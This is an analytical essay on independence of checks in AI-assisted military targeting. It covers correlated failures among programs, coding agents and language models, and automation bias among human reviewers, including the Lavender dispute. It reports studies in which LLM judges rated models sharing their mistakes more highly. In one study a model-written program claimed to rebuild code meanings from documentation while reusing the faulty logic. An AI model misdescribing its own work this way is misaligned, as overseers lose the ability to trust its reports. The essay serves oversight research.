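| Does best where the chain struggles | 9% | 4% | 1.7 | 0.6 |

It is less clear whether anyone can build the check in the last row. *Exploring Resiliency to Natural Image Corruptions in Deep Learning using Design Diversity* (2023), which applies the model to image classifiers, gives the conditions under which diverse design choices should reduce common failures. The choices must be logically unrelated, different factors must cause the common failures under each choice, and no method can be better overall than the others. Real pairs of methods are unlikely to meet all three conditions exactly.

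Littlewood and colleagues doubt that negative covariance has much practical use. They report one calculation from experimental data that found it, but they call the case rather contrived and say that nobody could currently justify assuming negative covariance in a real application. *Effectiveness of LLM-based Software Diversity for Reliability Improvement* (2026) also describes evidence from experiments on deliberately imposed diversity as scarce. However, using different methods can help even if they don't fail together less often than independent methods would. If two methods are equally reliable on average but tend to fail on different cases, a pair that uses both should fail together less often than a pair that uses one of them twice.

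Two checks can share errors even when they use different physical signals. In *Design Diversity* (2001), Littlewood, Popov and Strigini consider a nuclear reactor with two shutdown channels, one that reads temperature and one that reads pressure. They conclude that the channels will probably fail together more often than independent ones would, because an emergency that is hard for one design team to handle may be hard for the other. In targeting, a radar and a camera might both do badly with a vehicle parked under a roof.

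Using different methods also doesn't protect against a wrong input that they all accept. *The Illusion of Independent Quorums* (2026) makes this point about groups of AI agents that vote. If several models rely on the same target database, they are all most likely to be wrong where its entries are outdated.

How much a second check adds also depends on the decision rule. Littlewood and Miller's clearest results apply when one correct version is enough, as when any check can block a strike. In that case, if there are five versions to build and three equally good methods, a split of two, two and one is better than three, one and one. Littlewood and colleagues note that such results don't carry over to a majority vote of three, where diversity can even be harmful. If a staff adds one independent channel to two correlated ones and then takes a vote, the correlated pair may outvote the only check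 that detected a clinic.

### When a weaker check is worth more

The correlated check in the example has an average miss rate of 8.75 percent but misses 56 percent of the chain's own errors. An independent check therefore beats it with any miss rate below 56 percent. One that missed half of all errors would look terrible beside it in a test, yet would let through about 14.8 wrong proposals rather than 16.5. In general, an independent check with miss rate w lets fewer errors through than a correlated one with average miss rate s whenever

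w < ρ × s

An independent check can be even less accurate and still be the better addition when the correlated check is already in place, because most of the easy errors are gone by then. A second check of the same kind, which errs separately within each case, would reduce the 16.5 wrong proposals to 12.8. An independent check that missed 75 percent of errors would reduce them to 12.4. An exact rerun would leave all 16.5, so an independent check that caught any errors would be better.

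The comparison for a single target gives a similar result. The analyst who copied the label half the time had a likelihood ratio of 9 when judging the target afresh, but the analyst's agreement with a label the reviewer had already seen had a ratio of only about 1.7. Agreement from a poor independent sensor that labeled 80 percent of barracks and 40 percent of clinics "military" would be worth slightly more, with a ratio of 2. Agreement from an independent sensor with a ratio of 1.5 would be worth less.

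A weaker independent check is worse than a stronger one whose errors aren't very correlated with the chain's. If ρ were 1.5 instead of 6.4, the stronger check would miss about 13 percent of the chain's errors, compared with half for the weaker one. Littlewood and colleagues likewise warn software managers that a second method may be very different from the first but so unreliable that two versions built with the better method would fail together less often. Two mediocre but very different methods can also beat the two best ones, so neither reliability nor difference alone is enough to choose by.

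Improving the chain can reverse the ranking as well. Suppose the staff clean up the target database, and the chain's error rate in hard cases falls from 40 percent to 2 percent. The chain now produces 10.5 wrong proposals per thousand. The strong check lets about 1.3 of them through, and the independent check that misses half lets through about 5.3. The strong check is unchanged, but its ratio has fallen from 6.4 to 1.4 because the chain no longer makes most of its errors in the cases that are hard for the check.

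The comparison also depends on how many correct proposals each check rejects. If the independent check rejected 20 percent of them, it would block about 194 of 970 legitimate targets to stop 15 wrong ones. A commander might prefer to use such a check to decide which sites need another look, rather than to veto proposals. A noisy sensor can be useful in that role, and *Principles of Robot Autonomy* notes that even a noisier additional sensor can help reveal faults, though the benefit is more modest.

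All of this depends on knowing roughly what ρ is. Without any information about how the errors are related, the two averages are consistent with anything from none to all of the 29.5 wrong proposals passing. Bhardwaj and colleagues face the same problem in certifying chains of AI agents. Bounds that make no assumptions about dependence are often too loose to guarantee anything. Fitting a standard model of dependence can be worse, because if the model is wrong, more data makes the wrong answer look more precise. They instead measure how often the components succeed or fail together and claim only what those measurements support. In one four-stage system, adding four such measurements to the original ten raised the reliability they could guarantee from about 25 to 41 percent.

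Ghanem recommends measuring ρ separately for each type of error, and again whenever either model changes, which would take a lot of work for targeting. Planted errors can give the check's average miss rate fairly easily, but measuring its miss rate on the chain's own errors requires a collection of real wrong proposals. To find the 29.5 in the example, somebody would have to use sources outside the chain to establish what was actually at all 1,000 sites. Even then, 30 errors is a small sample, and if 16 or 17 of them had passed the check, the true ratio could plausibly be from about 4 to 8.

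## Do separately built programs and models fail on the same cases?

Separately built programs and models fail on the same cases more often than they would by chance. Experimenters have found this with programs written by students, programs written by AI coding agents, and language models. How often it happens depends on what the systems have in common, which can be hard to see from outside.

### The launch interceptor experiment

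In 1986, Knight and Leveson carried out the best-known test of the practice that Eckhardt and Lee modeled, in which several teams write the same program and a vote among the versions determines the output. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* used a task close to targeting. The program reads data representing radar reflections, determines whether they come from a threatening object, and if so signals the launch of an interceptor.

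Nine students at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine, each wrote a version of the program from the same written requirements. They were told not to discuss the project with each other. Each version then had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson used a different set of tests for each version, because a common set would have removed the same faults from all of them. They then ran the 27 versions on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a 28th program that had already gone through several million tests. A version failed on an input if any of its 241 outputs was wrong, including the intermediate results behind the launch decision.

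Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23 were correct on more than 99.9 percent of the inputs. But on some inputs eight programs failed together, and a statistical test rejected the hypothesis that the programs failed independently at the 99 percent level. The students had also named much the same parts of the problem as difficult, which fits Eckhardt and Lee's explanation that some inputs are hard for everyone.

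Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, a leading advocate of the technique, and three of his former students attacked the experiment for several years. They described the programs as casual classroom work, said that 200 tests were too few, and cited their own study, in which only one pair among the 82 faults removed before acceptance was identical. Knight and Leveson replied in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that identical faults were the wrong thing to count, because some of the faults that made their own versions fail together were in unrelated parts of the code. They also cited a NASA study of 20 programs from four universities, which used methods close to the critics' and also rejected the hypothesis that versions fail independently. John Kelly, one of the critics, took part in that study. Kelly and Knight were later co-authors of Eckhardt, Caglayan and colleagues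 (1991), *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*.

Mark Joseph, another of the former students, raised an objection that has more force in targeting than it had in that dispute. He argued that a group of versions gives a wrong answer only if its members make similar errors at the same time, because the system can detect the difference if they fail in different ways. Knight and Leveson replied that a program that produces no answer has also failed. That is true of a program that has to keep running, but some systems can stop safely. On the railways around Gothenburg in Sweden, the signals turn red if the outputs of two programs differ. A reviewer can likewise hold fire, so two checks that make different errors could still expose a bad proposal. But when the question is only whether a building is a military target, two wrong answers are always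 the same, so comparing them would not reveal the error.

The experiment covered a single problem, and the paper reporting it makes no claims about others. *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* (Butler and Finelli) argues that no experiment can justify assuming that separately built programs fail independently when the software must almost never fail. Wrong targets, by contrast, are probably common enough to count, provided somebody finds out what was really at each site.

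### The same task with coding agents

*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* repeated the experiment in 2026 with AI agents that write and test code. It used the original requirements, the same 200-test screening and another million random inputs. The researchers tried 69 combinations of agent software, model and programming language, and 48 produced a program that passed the screening.

Of those 48 programs, 27 never failed, a much better record than the students'. But two or more programs failed together on 429 inputs, when about 115 such inputs would be expected if the programs failed independently. Many of the failing programs made the same geometry mistake. To determine whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, they calculated the circle that passes through all three. That circle is not always the smallest one that contains the points, and it can be enormous if they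 lie almost in a line.

Writing the programs in different languages did little to prevent shared failures. The researchers could compare failures in 146 pairs of programs written in different languages, and in 81 of those pairs, both programs failed on exactly the same inputs.

Voting still reduced failures. The table gives the average failures per million inputs for single programs and for voting groups of three. The last column gives the highest average the groups could have if the programs failed independently, which is three times the square of the single programs' average failure rate.

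| Programs | One program | Vote of three | Vote of three, if independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27 by students, 1986 | 700 | 40 | At most 1.5 |
| 20 in the NASA study | 6,000 | 200 | At most 108 |
| 48 by coding agents, 2026 | 387 | 131 | At most 0.5 |

Voting is good at removing a mistake that only one program makes. In the 2026 experiment, a single bad program accounted for more than half of all failures, and any two sound programs would outvote it. But discarding that program would have reduced the average number of failures per program from 387 to about 173, so much of the gain from voting could have been achieved without voting. The three-program groups that still failed did so on an average of about 416 inputs each, because at least two of their members shared an error.

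Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) ran a broader study, *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, with 12 models, 224 programming-contest problems and five languages. They discarded programs that failed a few basic tests and compared the rest in pairs. On ordinary inputs, an average of 66 percent of pairs failed on the same tests significantly more often than chance would predict. The proportion rose to 72 percent on edge cases, such as the largest input a problem allows. The calculation treats all tests within each category as equally difficult, so some of this overlap may only reflect differences in difficulty.

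Having three programs vote raised average reliability from 0.88 to 0.90. This was 43 percent of the improvement expected if the programs had failed independently, and the share fell to 27 percent when all three came from the same model. Even the best pair of models, at 0.97, was slightly less reliable than the best single model, at 0.98. Asking the models for unconventional solutions made almost no difference.

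Nogueira and colleagues also inspected about 650 faulty programs by hand. For one problem, 34 programs failed in 16 different patterns, but most contained the same error in reasoning. They relied on overall quantities, such as the size of a grid, when the answer depended on how its contents were arranged. If the reviewers of a targeting chain see two checks fail on different buildings, they can't conclude from this alone that the checks have different weaknesses.

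### Does a better model or another vendor help?

Two accurate models will agree most of the time simply because both are usually right, so agreement alone is a poor measure of how similar their errors are. A measure called error consistency corrects for this:

k = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Two models agree here when both are right or both are wrong. Two independent models that are each 90 percent accurate would agree on 82 percent of questions, and k rises above zero only if they agree more often than that. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) refined the measure by counting two different wrong answers as a disagreement and by using the probability each model gave to each answer.

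They applied it to 130 language models on two large sets of multiple-choice questions, comparing each model with others of similar accuracy from different developers. More accurate models made more similar mistakes. Mistakes were only slightly more similar on harder questions, so difficulty doesn't seem to explain most of the trend.

The same study had nine models judge whether other models' answers were correct, without an answer key. The judges gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. One judge rated a small model from its own family 71 percent correct and a more accurate model from another family 67 percent correct. An automated reviewer in a targeting chain could likewise accept errors that it shares with the model it reviews.

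Nogueira and colleagues found that stronger models failed in more distinctive ways, which seems to contradict Goel and colleagues' finding. But Goel and colleagues compared strong models with each other, while Nogueira and colleagues also compared them with weak models. Their least correlated pair combined one of the strongest models with a middling one, and pairs of strong models achieved only a moderate share of the gain available from voting. The tasks also differed, since Nogueira and colleagues used contest programming and Goel and colleagues used multiple-choice questions. Neither study included the most capable models of 2026, so it is hard to say which trend applies to them.

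An observed correlation doesn't show what would happen if someone replaced one of the models. Bhardwaj and colleagues tested this directly in 18,000 missions that one AI agent started and another took over. When both agents ran the same model, both failed on 90 percent of the missions where at least one failed. Giving the second agent a different model weakened this association significantly. The researchers had predicted that using a model from a different vendor would weaken it further, but they found no measurable effect.

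This result suggests that a military can't obtain an independent check just by buying its second model from another company. Two companies can train on overlapping data or build on the same base model, and Ghanem notes that models with a common ancestor may be vulnerable to the same deceptive inputs. The result doesn't prove that the vendor never matters, though. The 90 percent may include some errors that the second agent inherited in the handover, as well as errors both agents would have made separately.

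What a checker has already seen may matter more. Sion and April (2026), in *Who Verifies the Builder?*, planted 46 faults in three pieces of software. An AI verifier that started without the builder's working context detected more of the faults than the builder's own tests did, but it occasionally expected the wrong behavior. A verifier from another provider didn't detect any more. The verifier without the builder's context was in a similar position to the analyst in the barracks example who hadn't seen the "barracks" label, although the study tested software verification, not image interpretation.

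### From text to images

Targeting models mostly work with images, while the experiments above used code and text. But correlated errors aren't limited to language models. Bhardwaj and colleagues cite a 2026 study in which McDonnell and colleagues had three learning systems, each built on a different kind of algorithm, classify network intrusions and hospital readmissions. The systems erred together 3.53 times as often as they would have if their errors were independent, and 57 percent of errors occurred when the systems agreed.

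Geirhos and colleagues devised error consistency in 2020 to compare the mistakes of image classifiers with those of people. In 2021 they reported early signs that image models trained on more data make mistakes more like human ones, according to Goel and colleagues. If the same is true of drone footage, a person who looks at the same picture as the model will become a less independent check as models improve, even without seeing the model's answer.

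Bad conditions can make the choice of a second image model almost irrelevant. Under the heaviest simulated cloud in Lehmann and colleagues' satellite-image tests, the networks were wrong on 85 percent of pictures on average. Two networks with that error rate must both be wrong on at least 70 percent of the pictures, however different their designs. They might still give different wrong labels, and a reviewer could take that disagreement as a sign that the ground is obscured.

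None of these studies measured how often a targeting model in military use fails on the same cases as the check on it. Their numbers are a good reason to measure this overlap in a real targeting chain, but a poor substitute for that measurement.

### Two catalogues and seven matching counts

Two calculations can use different languages and data structures and still share their most important part. Rovai (2026), in *Independent Verification Paths Are Not Independent*, describes how this happened in a project that compared two public catalogues of objects in Earth orbit, CelesTrak's satellite catalogue and the General Catalog of Artificial Space Objects (GCAT).

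The project counted seven kinds of problem, such as objects that one catalogue listed as in orbit and the other listed as gone. It calculated each count twice, once with a Python program that read the catalogue files directly and once with database queries on a graph of 2.3 million statements built from those files. The software would report a failure if any pair of counts differed. All seven pairs matched and the project published the numbers, but three of them were wrong.

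The largest error was in the count of objects that the catalogues disagreed about, which both calculations put at 932 and the later reference count put at 220. Each GCAT record has a code for the event that ended a phase of the object's flight. The software had a list of codes that meant "gone" and assumed that every other code meant "in orbit". For example, GCAT's record for the Gemini 8 capsule ends when it docked with another vehicle, while CelesTrak records its landing. Both records are correct, but the software counted them as a disagreement. About 500 of the 932 cases involved docking or attachment.

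The Python program and the program that built the graph imported this list and the catalogue file reader from the same module, so each code necessarily had the same meaning in both calculations.

The comparison also could not reveal the other two errors. The project reported 900 objects as missing from GCAT, but 278 of them were in a GCAT file that the project had never downloaded. It also reported that CelesTrak had lost track of 1,104 objects without disclosing it, but CelesTrak had disclosed this for ten of them.

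As a third check, a validation tool counted the same items in the same graph. It reported 3,564 problems, exactly the sum of six of the seven counts. The totals would have matched even if every count had been wrong, so the match did not confirm the results.

### How the errors came to light

Rovai's project made a second pass over the data because the results "felt thin", and found the mistakes then. It learned what the codes meant from GCAT's documentation, and found how many disagreements came from the misreading by examining 769 that the first write-up had left unexplained. The number of disagreements fell from 932 to 261.

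That correction was wrong too. It treated objects that had exploded or collided as destroyed, but many of them remain in orbit, damaged or as debris. Two examples are the satellites Iridium 33 and Cosmos 2251, which collided in 2009. GCAT keeps the later history of such objects in a separate file, which the project hadn't read. Including that file removed 42 objects from the count and added one, giving 220. A second count from another GCAT file gave 219. Rovai warns that a further pass could change the figure again.

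By then the project had built three automatic checks to stop the first kind of mistake from recurring. Two missed the error in the faulty correction. One checked only that every code had a category, which was now true, although two codes were in the wrong one. Another compared the downloaded files with GCAT's index, but only with the section that listed the main catalogues. The third grouped the remaining disagreements by type, and its output clearly showed the exploded and collided objects, but the people who read it took it as confirmation.

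### Asking a model for an independent calculation

Rovai then tested whether AI models would have avoided the original mistake. Rovai gave three Anthropic models the faulty code and asked them to write a second calculation of the count. Some requests were neutral. Others asked for an independent method or forbade sharing code with the first calculation, and some also included GCAT's definitions of the codes. Each model answered each of the five versions five times, for a total of 75 programs.

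Of these, 72 returned the faulty count of 932. Excluding the neutral requests, 57 of the remaining 60 programs did so. The definitions didn't help, since 29 of the 30 programs written with them in view also returned 932. One of those 29 was presented in its accompanying description as rebuilding the meaning of the codes directly from the documentation.

Only one program would have exposed the defect, because it stopped when it reached codes that nobody had classified and listed them. Of the other two exceptions, one failed to read the files properly and the other stopped because of a different problem.

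The experiment covers one task and one family of models, and the models couldn't look anything up. An agent with access to GCAT's website might have found the missing history file. But asking for independence wasn't enough to produce it here, and a reviewer who read the programs' comments could easily have believed the programs were independent.

Calculating every count twice can still catch ordinary programming errors. If one of the two programs had skipped a file or counted an object twice, the totals would probably have differed. To find out which errors the comparison can't catch, a project's team can list everything that both calculations import, as Rovai did from the source code. Somebody then has to check each shared item against the world or the documentation it came from, and that check can be wrong too, as the first correction was.

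A small change to the original rule would have prevented most of the damage. If the software had compared only objects whose codes it recognized as "gone" or "in orbit", and treated the rest as unknown, it would have returned 208 cases, all of which the later histories confirmed. A target database that keeps listing a building as a barracks until somebody reports otherwise is built on the same assumption as the faulty rule. If it marked old entries as unknown after a certain time, the reviewer would at least know which buildings to have checked again.

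## What do human reviewers do when they are asked to check a machine?

Reviewers often accept a machine's answer even when better evidence is on the same screen. In the experiments described here, people followed between 8 and 75 percent of the wrong advice they received. An independent channel therefore protects people only if the reviewer uses it, which depends partly on how a staff organizes the review.

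Automation bias, or trusting a machine's output too readily, leads to two kinds of error. Reviewers make a commission error when they act on the machine's wrong advice, such as by approving a strike on a clinic because the software labeled it a barracks. They make an omission error when they miss something because the machine didn't report it, such as a school next to the target.

Whether a reviewer could have avoided the error depends on what evidence they had and when they saw it:

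- The reviewer may have no independent evidence, as with the dawn footage of the barracks.
- The reviewer may have independent evidence but ignore it, or look at it and give it too little weight.
- The reviewer may examine the evidence and record a judgment before seeing the machine's answer.

### Accurate gauges beside a fallible aid

In *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick compared people's errors in a simulated flight task with and without a computer that monitored the aircraft and recommended actions. Skitka's *Automation*, a final report to NASA, gives the details of what appears to be the same experiment. Eighty students each completed eight short flights, using a joystick to track a moving target while they watched four gauges and a map. They had to press a button in response to certain readings and map positions. Half the students had an automated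 aid that displayed a message when a button press was due.

The aid failed to announce six of 100 such events and gave a wrong instruction on another six. The students had an independent channel in plain view, the gauges and map. The experimenters had told them that these were always right and that the aid could make mistakes.

Students without the aid missed an average of 0.18 of the six unannounced events (3 percent), while students with the aid missed 2.44 (41 percent). When the aid gave a wrong instruction, they followed it 65 percent of the time, and nearly a quarter of them did so all six times.

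Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) said the results should cause alarm about modern cockpits. But the students with the aid did better overall, responding correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, compared with 84 for those without it, so taking the aid away would have made them worse at the task. In targeting, though, five more correct responses might not make up for a few more strikes on clinics.

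The students followed the aid even though they thought it made mistakes. On average they estimated it was right about 82 percent of the time, when the true figure was 94 percent. Both kinds of error were more common among students who felt that the aid had taken over responsibility for the gauges and the map.

Skitka then tried several remedies on 144 other students, who worked alone or in pairs. Adding a second person made no measurable difference, although that person also had multiplication problems to do. Displaying the word "Verify" with every instruction made no measurable difference either, nor did telling people during training that they must check each one. Training that explained the two kinds of error reduced commission errors to an average of 2.59 out of six, compared with 3.84 after the ordinary training, but had no effect on omission errors.

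Making people answer for their decisions may not help much. In an experiment by Mosier, Skitka and Heers with pilots of aircraft with computerized cockpits, imposing accountability had no significant effect. Pilots who said they felt accountable did double-check the automation more often and make fewer errors, but they may have been more careful people to begin with. Some pilots also "remembered" expected signals that had never appeared. If reviewers do the same, their account of what they checked before a strike is weak evidence of what they saw.

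### Opening the data without using it

Skitka's experiment couldn't establish whether the students had looked at the gauges. Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, solved this by hiding the readings. Their 56 engineering students had to find faults in a simulated spacecraft's life-support system. When a student clicked on a reading, it appeared for ten seconds, and the software recorded the click.

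Forty-two of the students had an aid that diagnosed the faults. They had trained for most of a day and passed a test on the system, and the experimenters had explicitly warned them to check each diagnosis. The aid diagnosed 18 faults correctly and then got one wrong. Eighteen of the 42 students accepted the wrong diagnosis. Of the 14 students who worked without an aid, 13 diagnosed the same fault correctly.

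Of the 18 students who accepted the aid's wrong diagnosis, 11 had opened every reading they needed to see that it was wrong. On average, the students who accepted it spent less time on each reading than those who caught the mistake. They kept to the pace they had used when the aid was right, while the others slowed down. Manzey and colleagues conclude that people may discount evidence that contradicts the aid, or look at it without taking it in.

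In earlier studies by the same group, between 21 and 75 percent of participants accepted a wrong diagnosis, and most of those who did had skipped part of the check. So some reviewers skip checks, while others complete them and still accept the wrong answer, and a military needs to know which problem it has to prevent it. Making the second channel easier to open would help a reviewer who never opens it, but not one who opens the new footage, sees people outside the building, and mistakes patients for soldiers. A log showing that the footage was opened wouldn't distinguish that mistake from a proper check.

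The form of the advice may also matter. Manzey and colleagues describe an experiment by Sarter and Schroeder in which pilots had to deal with ice on their aircraft. One aid showed where the ice was, and another also recommended what to do. When the aids were wrong, the pilots did worse than without any aid, even though the feel of the aircraft contradicted the display. Their performance dropped more with the aid that recommended an action. Manzey and colleagues found no such difference among the three aids they compared, so it isn't clear that a targeting display would be much safer if it showed only what the sensors had detected.

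### Friend or enemy?

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, used a task closer to targeting. They asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to decide whether an aircraft in a picture belonged to their own military or an adversary's, based on the shape of its wings, wing tips and tail. After five practice rounds with feedback, each person had 10 or 7 seconds to classify each of ten partly hidden aircraft. In most rounds, they then saw a recommendation attributed to an AI algorithm or a human analyst and could keep or change their answer. The recommendations were right or wrong at random.

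People changed their answers 23 percent of the time. For AI advice, the predicted rate was 20 percent among people who knew least about AI, 25 percent among those who knew a little more, and 16 percent among those who knew most. Horowitz and Kahn take this as evidence that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI. But they counted every change, including those from wrong to right, so the rates measure how much the advice influenced people rather than how many errors it caused. Participants also averaged only 2.65 correct answers in five practice rounds, barely better than guessing, so they had little to lose by taking advice.

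In May 2025 the researchers gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compares them with 702 university-educated people aged 25 or under from the original survey. In the easier rounds, where the picture contained enough information to find the right answer, the cadets switched to the AI's answer an estimated 8.3 percent of the time when it was wrong, compared with 18.2 percent for the survey group.

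Kahn and colleagues' comparison of cadets with a public sample is the most direct evidence so far on how future officers handle AI advice about targets, and it is more encouraging than the cockpit experiments. They suggest that military education may explain the difference between the two groups but say they can't prove it. The public sample answered in 2022, before most people had used a chatbot, and the cadets had done much better in the practice rounds, with 77 percent correct against 52 percent. The estimates adjust for practice scores and AI knowledge, but not for every other difference between cadets and civilians. The cadets were also answering a 12-minute survey for a small amount of course credit, which is very different from reviewing a queue of real proposals on a night shift.

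The cadets changed their answers 8.5 percent of the time when told that the adviser had been extensively tested, and 4.6 percent when told that its testing was unfinished. Kahn and colleagues see this as well-calibrated trust, which it would be if the description were true, but the "tested" adviser was right no more often than the other one. The cadets were relying on a claim they had no way to check, and a reviewer who sees "93 percent" beside a proposal is in much the same position.

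The study also reports that cadets rejected correct AI advice in 44.4 percent of trials, about the same as the public. This figure is hard to interpret because it seems to include trials in which the cadet and the AI already agreed. With 236 cadets, five easy rounds each and AI advice in four rounds out of nine, there would be about 524 easy trials with AI advice, whether or not the cadet and the AI agreed, and the study counts 516. If the trials with agreement are included, a cadet who was right from the start and kept the same answer may have been counted as rejecting correct advice.

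In the harder rounds, one of the three features was completely hidden, so participants couldn't reliably check the advice against the picture. People in the nine-country survey switched in response to AI advice only about 3.5 percentage points more often in those rounds. They didn't defer much more, but they had no good basis for rejecting wrong advice.

### Why a reviewer should answer before seeing the machine's answer

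Reading the machine's answer first costs a reviewer some independence, as Ghanem warned, because the reviewer's errors then depend on the machine's. Suppose that a reviewer working alone would miss 10 percent of wrong proposals. If the reviewer sees the label first and simply adopts it 40 percent of the time, the miss rate becomes

0.4 + 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.46

The reviewer now misses 46 percent of the machine's errors instead of 10 percent. This might not show in the reviewer's overall accuracy, because copying a correct label causes no error. If the machine is right 97 percent of the time, copying its labels might even improve that accuracy.

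The same formula gives a rough estimate of how often students in the experiments copied the aid. In Manzey and colleagues' experiment, one of the 14 unaided students got the critical fault wrong, compared with 18 of the 42 who had the aid, as would be expected if 38 percent of the aided students had copied the diagnosis and the rest had worked unaided. Skitka's students missed 3 percent of the unannounced events without the aid and 41 percent with it, as would be expected if 39 percent of the time they had assumed nothing was wrong because the aid had announced nothing. The two figures are probably close by coincidence, since the tasks were very different and the error rate for the unaided engineering students rests on one person's mistake.

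Seeing the answer can also change how people judge the rest of the evidence. Ghanem cites a study by Perry and colleagues in which people with an AI assistant wrote less secure code than people without one, but were more likely to believe it was secure.

A reviewer can avoid this by recording a judgment first. Ghanem cites work by Buçinca and colleagues, who found that people relied less on wrong AI advice when they had to form their own view before seeing it. The aircraft experiments also used this order, which may be one reason the cadets followed so little wrong advice. But neither experiment included a group that saw the advice first, so nobody can tell how much the order contributed.

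In target vetting, an analyst checking the barracks could receive the coordinates and a new daytime video without the word "barracks", write down what the building appears to be, and only then open the proposal. The staff would have to remove the label from the map as well as from the proposal, and mix in buildings that nobody has proposed to strike. Otherwise the analyst already knows that the machine classified every building in the queue as a target. If the analyst later changes the judgment, both versions should stay on file so that a commander can see, for example, that the analyst first identified the building as a clinic.

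Answering first preserves whatever independent evidence the reviewer has, but doesn't create any, which is why the analyst needs the new video.

### Planted errors and explanations

People check a machine less when it is nearly always right. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Lyell and Coiera, who found that people made significantly more errors with constantly accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varied. Improving targeting software could therefore make its reviewers worse at catching the errors that remain.

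Ghanem proposes planting known errors among the real cases so that reviewers regularly see one. In the earlier example of 1,000 proposals, about 30 were wrong. If 50 reviewers shared those proposals in a day, each would check 20 and see a wrong one about every second day. Planting one error per reviewer per day would nearly triple that rate. The staff could also use the 50 planted errors each day to measure how often reviewers miss one.

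The evidence that planting wrong proposals keeps reviewers alert is indirect. In the earlier studies that Manzey and colleagues describe, participants who had never seen the automated aid fail in training were more likely to accept its diagnoses without a proper check. In their second experiment, a failure of the aid changed people's behavior more than a run of correct diagnoses did. Neither result shows that planted errors would keep a reviewer alert through months of real work. Reviewers might learn to recognize the planted cases, especially if the staff used obvious mistakes, so real wrong proposals from the past would be better material. Somebody outside the review would have to keep a list of the planted proposals and make sure none of them reached a pilot.

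Explanations are a popular alternative, but people can accept a wrong answer along with its explanation. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found evidence of automation bias in nine of the studies it collected and none in four others. Five of the nine had recruited people through Amazon's online marketplace for small paid tasks and given them work in which they had no stake or expertise, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. The evidence was much weaker or absent when experts did a task from their own job. The survey suggests that many participants in the other studies had no reason to review the advice properly.

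That is a fair objection to applying these results to targeting officers, who have every reason to care, but it doesn't explain all the results. The students in Manzey and colleagues' study had trained for hours and opened almost all the necessary readings, and some of them still accepted the wrong diagnosis. In 2023, Dratsch and colleagues found that wrong computer recommendations made radiologists at every level of experience less accurate at reading mammograms, which is part of their own work.

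The type of explanation may matter more than whether there is one. According to a 2025 review by Romeo and Conti, cited by Kahn and colleagues, the most effective designs prompt people to engage critically with the machine's output and verify it independently. Explanations that are simplistic or hard to follow can increase misplaced trust, particularly among people who know little about AI. By that standard, "matches a barracks recorded eight years ago; no visit since" would be useful because it gives the reviewer something to check, while a polished paragraph on why the building resembles a barracks might increase misplaced trust.

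### Lavender

The best-known dispute about what reviewers do in a real war concerns Lavender, a system the Israeli army has used in Gaza to search large databases of suspected combatants. In April 2024 the magazine +972 and the Hebrew news site Local Call published the first detailed account, based on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers. According to the officers, Lavender marked people as suspected militants, and reviewers often spent about 20 seconds on each person before authorizing a strike. They said reviewers mainly checked whether the person was a man, which they could tell from a recorded voice, and did not have to examine the raw intelligence behind the marking. They also said that about 90 percent of the markings in an early sample were found to be correct.

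The army denied using AI to identify militants or predict whether someone is one. It described the system as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources. It said its directives require analysts to examine each target independently and verify that the target meets the definitions in international law and the army's additional restrictions.

Kahn and colleagues partly side with the army. Citing a December 2024 Washington Post investigation, they consider the early reports of decisions made in seconds "likely incorrect". They think the use of Lavender reflected the level of confidence Israeli commanders were willing to accept.

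The length of the reviews and what the reviewers looked at are both in dispute. An independent examination may not have taken place even where a rule required it, and interviews with six officers don't establish what happened in every unit. The meaning of "independent" also matters, because a second analyst could work independently of the first and still rely on the same intercepts and database entries.

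If the officers' description is accurate, the voice check gave separate evidence on only a small part of the question. Suppose that ten of every 100 markings were wrong and three of those ten people were women. Listening to the voice would catch those three errors but miss the seven civilian men, however long the reviewer listened. This case also differs from that of the students who overlooked a gauge, because by the officers' account the procedure didn't require anyone to look at the other evidence.

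If Kahn and colleagues are right, the decision that mattered came earlier, when commanders chose how much doubt to accept. They point out that an army could order its staff to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy justifies. Training individual reviewers to resist automation bias wouldn't prevent the resulting errors, because they would come from the order.

### Should the limits be in the design instead?

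Some writers conclude that a person approving strikes in real time can't be the main safeguard. In an article for the Modern War Institute at West Point, the management scholar Michael Santoro gives the example of soldiers looking for a white van that intelligence has linked to a threat, when any white van they see might carry explosives or a family. Santoro argues that if contextual clues, such as how the van moves, are systematic enough to guide a soldier, engineers can build them into a model, and that if they aren't, the soldier is relying on intuition under stress. Either way, somebody has to decide how many missed threats to accept to avoid killing civilians, and Santoro thinks commanders should settle this in advance and build it into the system. Operators would then watch for signs that the whole system was going wrong, instead of second-guessing individual targets.

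Kahn (2025), in *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading*, warns that having a person oversee a machine creates a false sense of security. She notes that the US Navy instructs F/A-18 pilots to keep their hands off the control stick during a catapult launch because the computer handles the launch better. She recommends testing, doctrine and training.

The experiments support much of Santoro's argument. If people follow a wrong instruction two times out of three even with an accurate gauge beside it, an approval button is a poor final safeguard. But the argument is about an operator "with no more information than the system itself possesses", and an operator with an independent channel has more. If someone at a checkpoint has just looked inside the van, a soldier who hears the report over the radio knows something that no setting chosen in advance could contain.

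Design limits also act on the average error rate. For example, a commander can require 95 percent confidence before the software proposes a target. This may well reduce the number of wrong proposals, but no confidence threshold corrects an outdated database entry.

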